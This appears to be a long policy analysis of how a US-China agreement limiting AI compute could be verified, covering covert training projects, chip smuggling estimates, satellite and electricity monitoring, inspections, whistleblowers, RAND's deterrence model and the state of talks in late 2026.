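At 40% utilisation, 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents would perform 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second. They would pass the MIRI draft's limit on a single training run in 28 minutes and reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. A hundred thousand H100s would need five months to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about the size of run that Fithian attributes to GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI probably used faster chips.

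A covert project of this size could therefore copy a frozen frontier model soon after the deal, if it knew how. Getting well ahead of that model would take much longer, because finding out what works takes a great many experiments. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, the combined hundredfold cut would make it 36 times slower.

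In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would otherwise be doing AI research. The table compares covert projects of several sizes with those 100 million:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Research slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 72 days | 130 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 29 days | 60 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 10 days | 26 |
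| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 5 days | 16 |

If an intelligence explosion took a year at full speed, the median secret project would need about 26 years, with a range of 10 to 45 years across Larsen's interval. This is consistent with the project's claim that a covert effort would need more than a decade. But the calculation extends Larsen's rough guess well beyond the tenfold cut it was made for, and published research would shorten the time needed.

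One reader of Larsen's list thinks that even 1.5 million chips is far too many. He assumes that a human brain performs about one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second, which is roughly an H100's peak speed. On that assumption, the covert project would have the computing power of more than a million brains. How alarming that is depends on the project's algorithms. Today's models need far more data than a person does to learn most things, and a team that secretly closed this gap could do a lot with a million chips. If the team had to rely on today's methods, the table would be a better guide to what it could do.

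### Why a covert project might fall behind

A secret project would need good training data as well as chips. It couldn't openly hire thousands of experts to write practice tasks, and it would have no customers whose use of the model showed where it failed. It might make up for this by distillation, training its model on the answers of a better one. Anyone with an account can collect answers from a lawful model, and Larsen's list of unsolved problems includes finding better ways to limit what a covert project could gain from them.

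A secret project could move even faster by stealing a frontier model's weights, skipping the ten days of training and using the model for research at once. In the scenario, the governments become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent such theft, and they resume training. Larsen says the date could slip without harming the plan, but the parties must eventually agree on whether weight theft is possible.

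Electricity is harder to steal than chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so a secret project with 1.5 million H100s would need about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more computation per watt. If the chips of 2029 were four times as efficient, the same amount of computation would need about 500 megawatts, which the project could spread over 50 sites of 10 megawatts each.

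Chips also wear out. If 5% failed each year and the project couldn't replace them, about 60% of its original stock would be left after ten years. Under Plan A, the declared stock keeps growing, so the rest of the world would have better models and far more computing to defend itself with. Under a halt like MIRI's, the declared sites would not advance, and a project with perhaps 100,000 chips could matter much more. But if the treaty also closed the chip factories, the project would have nowhere to get new chips.

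Even a secret project that succeeded might be exposed before it could use its advantage. If it had to build robots and factories to turn a better AI into military power, other governments would probably see the construction, but they would not get that warning before a cyberattack, which requires no construction.

### Tracing chips through factories and dealers

Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how well records work in practice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about 3% of the world's stock at the time, four times the 0.75% in Plan A's median estimate.

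The estimate combines two methods. The first follows chips out of lawful supply chains, using indictments and news reports. Known allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up most of them:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found only about 86,000.

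The Megaspeed case is a small-scale example of the subtraction method. It also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it doesn't reveal where missing chips are. The 50,000 missing chips may not be in China, and nobody has proved in court that they are.

Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling has been noticed by investigators. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, with a median of 25%, partly because tax authorities detect about that share of tax evasion. The total would be 375,000 if the 300,000 were 80% of it, and 3 million if they were 10%.

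The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. Both numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is 38 to 150 dealers, and each might sell anywhere from a couple of hundred to 12,000 chips a year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings that gave stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that the data are patchy and likely unreliable.

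The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which is some reassurance. They aren't fully independent, though, since several cases appear in both.

For a treaty, how long smuggling takes to detect may matter more than how much is smuggled. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes a Texas company, Hao Global, that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using falsified shipping records. The company and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025, five months after the last shipments. Epoch AI argues that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Late detection still helps to measure smuggling, but a covert project could finish a large training run in less time than prosecutors take to prepare an indictment.

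Inspections didn't always prevent diversion. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted, so the visit apparently failed.

Plan A's controls should be tighter than today's. One government now polices the chip trade while the other lets dealers sell the chips openly. Under the deal, both would have inspectors at the factories. But the cheater would be a state, with more money and better forgers than private smugglers have. Factory records can also be misleading. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC made millions of advanced chip dies for Chinese firms' AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules.

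The verifier would also start with an imprecise count of existing chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it rents abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, twice the size of Plan A's median covert project. Existing chips will matter less by 2029 if the world's stock grows as fast as the scenario assumes and smuggling doesn't grow with it. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, measured in computing power.

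New chips could report their locations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists automatic location tracking among ten ways to detect violations, but says methods of this kind need more research. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. If a chip stopped answering, the verifier would know it was missing but couldn't use this method to find it.

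### Satellites, electricity and public documents

In arms control, "national technical means" are verification methods that one state can use without the other's permission. Wasil and colleagues list five for AI: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, which is enough to spot a data centre's large cooling units and deliveries of equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare and to plan its inspections. A government could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant, where heavy equipment and heat are normal.

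Even sites that nobody is hiding are hard to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, compiled from public information, and estimates that it covers only 10% to 20% of those that exist. An intelligence agency would do better with its own satellites and intercepts, but it would also be looking for sites that someone had tried to hide.

A verifier can estimate how much computing happens in a building by measuring the electricity that reaches it. It would need figures for individual sites, because national statistics are too coarse. A two-gigawatt load running all year uses about 18 terawatt-hours, roughly 0.2% of China's electricity consumption. Wasil and colleagues suggest getting site figures through espionage or from meters on the grid, and caution that rough measurements may reveal only large violations. A site that draws 10 megawatts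 looks much like an ordinary factory, but it could power about 7,000 H100s, which would reach the MIRI draft's training limit in four days.

Banks can also help detect secret purchases of chips. In the United States, they report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. In the early 2010s, one such report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. A treaty might require banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware. Buyers usually evade this kind of reporting by using shell companies, and the Texas smugglers also used shell transactions.

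Some evidence of chip purchases is public. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military has been acquiring advanced American chips. A military hiding a project from a treaty partner would presumably stop publishing such documents, but its older ones would still show which units and suppliers to watch.

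### Inspecting suspect sites

Satellite images and bank records can make a site look suspicious, but someone usually has to go inside to confirm or rule out a violation. For this purpose, a party can request a challenge inspection, which demands access to a site that the other party has not declared.

An inspector looking for hidden chips has a fairly simple job, because a room full of AI servers is recognisable by its thick power cables and heavy cooling. The inspector doesn't need to see any data, so the host could cover up unrelated secrets first. A state couldn't move a million chips in the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows. It might clear out a small site, but the power supply and cooling would remain, and satellites could photograph the trucks leaving.

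Getting permission is the harder problem, since under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it. Even so, no member state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing and invites retaliation.

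Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could also discourage obstruction by agreeing in advance to treat refusing an inspection as a violation, or to presume that a state which refuses is hiding something, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would deter refusals, but each side would also have to trust the other not to demand access to missile bases on weak evidence. A yearly quota of inspections that neither side could veto might be a workable compromise. With ten visits a year and 50 hidden sites among 1,000 plausible ones, inspectors choosing at random would have a 40% chance of visiting at least one hidden site. If other evidence narrowed the list to 200 sites, including all 50 hidden ones, the chance would rise to about 95%.

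### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

The search for hidden sites depends heavily on whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, the three of Baker and colleagues' six layers that rely on people.

Secrets get harder to keep as more people share them. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting the project, independently of the others. With 1,000 employees, the chance that somebody reports it is 63% in the first year and over 99% within five years. With 100 employees, those chances fall to about 10% and 39%. The organizers of a covert project would therefore try to keep it small, which would be easier if AI agents did most of the research.

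Financial rewards can make people more likely to report a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds shared $83 million out of a $415 million settlement. A secret government project pays no fine, so treaty members would have to fund the rewards themselves.

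The larger obstacle is that a government might physically or digitally prevent its employees from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues note this risk and propose regular in-person interviews. If inspectors interviewed everyone in certain jobs, an employee with something to report wouldn't have to stand out by asking for a meeting. But people on a covert project may not be on the interview list, and inspectors would have to notice that some well-known chip engineers had stopped turning up.

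Interviews work mainly by exposing inconsistencies. According to Baker and colleagues, their value depends on how well accomplices to a secret project can lie. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more useful. In Plan A's scenario, lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI auditors are among the reasons the parties are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Neither technology is ready, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detection.

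Countries can use spies, hacking and intercepted communications to look for hidden sites without anyone's permission. But an intelligence agency often can't show its evidence to other countries without exposing its source, so they may not believe the accusation. The United States might be fairly sure that China had a hidden site and still lack the "unambiguous evidence" that Plan A's estimate refers to. A challenge inspection would then be useful because both sides could see what was at the site.

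### How independent the methods are

Baker and colleagues call their six verification layers "largely independent". The layers give less protection against a covert project if it can defeat several of them with the same precautions.

Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each have a 50% chance of exposing a project within a year. If they are independent, at least one of them succeeds 87.5% of the time. But a government with a very good security service could weaken all three by isolating its staff, coaching them for interviews and catching foreign agents. Suppose each method works 10% of the time against such a government and 90% of the time against a careless one, and that the two kinds of government are equally common. Each method still works half the time on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 64%. Against a careful government, it is 27%.

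Other methods also share weaknesses. One shell company can mislead both customs officers and banks, and a data centre inside a power plant is harder to find by either its heat or its electricity use. The best combinations use methods that fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a government may hide a building perfectly and still be unable to account for 50,000 chips that a factory recorded selling to it.

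Old records are especially valuable because companies, banks and customs offices created them before anyone knew what a treaty would require. Plan A's estimate assumes that the cheater starts a year before the deal. Larsen asks whether governments or private companies could do something soon that would make covert projects far less viable. One inexpensive candidate is to keep a complete register of who buys AI chips, with serial numbers, starting now, while most buyers still have no reason to lie.

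## What the United States and China could accept

No search will find every hidden chip, so before signing an agreement, each government has to decide how much doubt it can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven.

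No seismologist had calculated either number. Suppose that 100 tremors a year looked suspicious and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3% chance of finding the test with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. Neither would satisfy anyone who wanted certainty, but someone who thought Moscow wouldn't risk even a small chance of exposure might accept three or seven visits. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the ban they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

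Governments negotiating over AI chips would have to agree on the smallest undeclared training run that inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and with what probability. Engineers can estimate what a monitoring system would miss, but the governments would have to decide whether those misses are acceptable.

Opponents of a treaty can also exploit the uncertainty. In the test-ban debate, they pointed to decoupling, muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on geology, construction and what other traces the tester left. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was and what a country would lose if caught cheating. Opponents of an AI agreement could use training spread over many small sites in the same way. Developers can train models like this, but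 nobody knows on what scale a government could do it in secret.

### How better monitoring exposes more secrets

Daley argues that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures one side can also show it the other's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a war. He draws on political science research, including *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for controlling it. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, which is the problem inspectors would have faced under the Biological Weapons Convention.

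A large AI data centre is nearly as easy to spot as a missile silo, but its chips may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

A facility that releases only a verdict, such as Cankaya's, would hide most of this. Lawfare gives an optimistic assessment of whether the United States and China could verify a treaty with methods of this kind. Daley is less confident, because results that each reveal very little can reveal more together. A year of certificates that a site obeyed the rules, with dates and chip counts, may show how often a company starts large experiments and how often its equipment fails. A rival could compare the certificates with electricity use, satellite images and job advertisements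 to guess when the next model will be ready. It could also keep the records until it had better AI to analyse them.

Daley thinks this creates a vicious circle. A government that fears spying hands over less data, so the other government becomes less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents then demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better technology doesn't necessarily help. In 1963, Washington demanded seven visits and Moscow offered three. If a better way of analysing inspections had let Washington accept five, but had also let inspectors learn so much more from each visit that Moscow offered only one, the gap would still have been four visits.

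Daley's remedy is to measure the leaks. The inspecting body would state what each device could reveal beyond compliance, test this under repeated queries, limit how long it kept the data, and let the inspected state audit its handling of the data. He cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown this for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

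### A warning instead of a limit

Daley tests his argument on an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor it. The agreement would put no cap on AI, so both countries could keep training larger models, though without being able to surprise each other with one.

This arrangement could be easier to accept than Plan A or the MIRI draft, since neither country has to stop anything. It works only if both sides expect any lead to be temporary. A government that thought the first very advanced AI would give it a permanent advantage would have good reason to conceal its progress, particularly if it was ahead. The government that was behind would want warning of the other's progress much more than the leader would.

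### RAND's model of restraint

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, uses game theory to work out when two rival states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) might agree to hold back. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The model has two stages. In the first, each state chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what it would do for domestic reasons. It might register chips, license companies, audit data centres and require incident reports. In the second, each state repeatedly chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives, and neither can directly observe what the other is doing.

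Cheating in secret is tempting because the rival keeps holding back until it finds out. A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows when the risk of getting caught is enough to deter it. Suppose each year of mutual restraint is worth one unit to a state, compared with an open race, and cheating brings a one-off gain of two units. If the rival catches the cheat, restraint ends and the cheat loses all the remaining years. The chance of detection, multiplied by the years left, must therefore be at least two:

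| Years left before AGI | Chance of detection needed | Chance needed if the cheat also fears a catastrophe costing it one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | Even 100% is not enough | 100% |

Fairly poor monitoring is enough to deter cheating with ten years left, but even perfect monitoring fails with one year left, because a state that cheats has too little of the agreement left to lose. The exception is a state that also fears what it is building. This is why RAND finds that verification deters cheating less as AGI seems nearer. The states' beliefs about when AGI will arrive matter more here than the true date, so an impressive new model could weaken an agreement even if AGI were still far off. The gain from cheating would probably rise too, which would make the problem worse than the table shows.

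Fear of catastrophe deters a state from cheating only to the extent that the state expects to be harmed too. RAND warns that this fear won't deter a state that cheats mainly to reach AGI first, so detection is still necessary.

An immediate punishment would help. If the cheat also lost chips worth three units to it, a 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter it with one year left. Plan A's kill switches might impose that loss, provided the other government was willing to use them. RAND recommends preparing another kind of deterrent, which would make a state's position after AGI depend on how it behaved before. For instance, the parties might agree to share the benefits of AGI only with states that had complied. But this would deter a cheat only if it still needed something from the others once it had AGI.

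The model also makes domestic regulation part of foreign policy. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove they are complying. Confidential reports to Washington, which the FRONTIER Act would require, wouldn't satisfy Beijing, but without something like them American officials would have little evidence to offer. Even if both sides prefer restraint, they may fail to achieve it, because neither wants to pay for oversight if it doubts the other will. RAND suggests that a state could help its rival pay for monitoring, since restraint depends on whether the side with the higher cost will accept it.

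### What the two countries' researchers could build first

On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper on how their governments might begin verification. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries and describes how to turn general goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "AI must remain under human control" is too vague to verify, but an inspector could test the claim that "no training run at this site exceeded 10^24 FLOP".

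They regard oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. These correspond roughly to audits by people, cryptographic evidence and equipment in data centres. They don't claim that all these methods are ready, and say that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They also want both sides to trust the research itself, which would probably mean doing some of it together.

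Verification methods that protect secrets have some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that cryptography already makes such methods possible. Governments would still have to decide what to prove, but it helps that scholars in both countries are asking for similar tools.

Nuclear arms control offers a model for joint work. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI researchers don't have two decades, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises. A panel that both countries trust could serve as the red team that Amodo Design wants, without publishing instructions for cheating.

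The United States has considered joint exercises with China before. The Nautilus Institute (2015), an American security research group, reproduces a plan for a test-ban inspection exercise in which mixed American and Chinese teams would play both the inspectors and the inspected side. American and Chinese AI engineers could run a similar exercise in a small data centre that holds no secrets. The engineers trying to cheat would learn how hard the monitor is to fool, while the inspectors would find out what information it reveals by accident.

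*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to. Under this approach, the two countries might begin by registering chips and testing taps at one site each. The paper also concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on chip-intensive AI development would be no harder than the verification nuclear inspectors have already achieved.

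### Why many people doubt there will be a treaty

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, interviewed negotiators of earlier arms-control agreements, who were sceptical about the prospects for an AI treaty. Some American analysts think even trying would be a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. They also expect China to gain from slowing other countries down while it tries to speed up.

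The argument about counting is only partly convincing, since inspectors can count chips and factories even if they can't count AI. The argument about China is stronger, because China would benefit from a treaty it could break undetected. But that is a reason to insist on good verification, and the same reasoning applies equally to Chinese fears about America.

China has particular reasons to distrust monitoring built into American chips. By July 2025, American legislators had proposed that exported AI chips be able to report their location. That month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

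Reports from American chips may matter less each year. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He thought China was probably many years behind and described American companies' lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If his colleagues agree, the United States is in the position of Daley's leader and has less to gain from an agreement than China does.

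US export controls could also discourage Chinese companies from declaring the chips they rent abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted these companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. A verifier would want them to declare all the chips they rent abroad, but those declarations might show the US government which contracts to cancel. The two governments would need either to promise not to use treaty declarations to enforce export controls or to settle the dispute over the controls first.

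### What happens when one side catches the other

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests and using decoupling to hide them (Ford 2026, *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*). According to Weitz, American officials supported the accusation by releasing details about two small events that a seismic station in eastern Kazakhstan had detected more than five years earlier, on 22 June 2020. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so nobody could use it to demand an inspection of the site.

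A compute agreement couldn't wait nearly that long. Suppose an undeclared training run takes 120 days. If sensors flag it on day 20 and inspectors confirm it on day 60, the run is only half finished, and the other government can demand that the owner switch off the chips. If confirmation comes on day 130, the model is finished and someone may have copied it. Punishing the cheat might still deter others, but it wouldn't undo the violation. Daley therefore wants evidence to arrive during training, with a fast procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

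The parties would also agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley's examples include closer inspection and suspending access to each other's markets. These would give Plan A some of the responses it lacks between complaining and destroying a rival's compute. A company that filed a late declaration might face a month of extra inspections, while a government that hid a large training run might lose trade worth billions, and the kill switches would remain available.

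A government can also impose small penalties before it is certain that a violation occurred. If the only response is to destroy the other side's chips, it will want overwhelming evidence, which it may not get in time. A 30% chance of a violation may be enough to justify demanding a few extra visits. The agreement should probably also treat a violation more leniently when a state discovers it at one of its own companies and reports it, because otherwise the domestic oversight that RAND recommends would mainly produce evidence against the government that funds it.

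A joint technical panel could review ambiguous evidence and report how likely it thinks a violation is, but the US and Chinese governments would make the final decision themselves, and each would be judging its main rival. Clear penalties would make their reactions easier to predict but wouldn't force either government to accept a verdict.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

Official talks have not yet reached any of this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces them to the May 2026 summit in Beijing, after which China announced an AI dialogue and the United States at first issued no matching statement. The two sides held their first dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

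Later that month, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". In both, the stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and another exchange is due in or by November.

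On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This item is the closest to verification, because governments need common tests before they can check whether a model passed them. But they can compare methods without letting anyone inspect a model or a data centre.

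Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

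This promise resembles the two countries' November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes as a basis for wider talks about military AI. The new promise is harder to check because it covers much more than nuclear weapons. An inspector could see that a weapons system had a button for human approval, but not whether an officer would have to press it in a war.

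Verification doesn't seem to have been on the agenda in Shenzhen. The public accounts mention safety, human control and further cooperation, but not inspections or monitoring equipment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military promise would work. It is also unclear from these accounts whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting.

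Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders want regulations. At the Shenzhen summit, however, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". An agreement in which each government regulated its own companies and checked the other's might fit both statements, though Trump has also promised not to stifle AI.

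A U.S.-China dialogue on AI risks could give verification engineers from both countries a place to meet. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, adapted from an existing channel between the two militaries. A subgroup could start testing verification equipment even if neither government had agreed to any limits.

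Trump and Xi are expected to meet once more in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and China has threatened to retaliate against the latest chip controls. The two leaders have also promised an action plan for a more stable relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. They could include a joint test of monitoring equipment in that plan.
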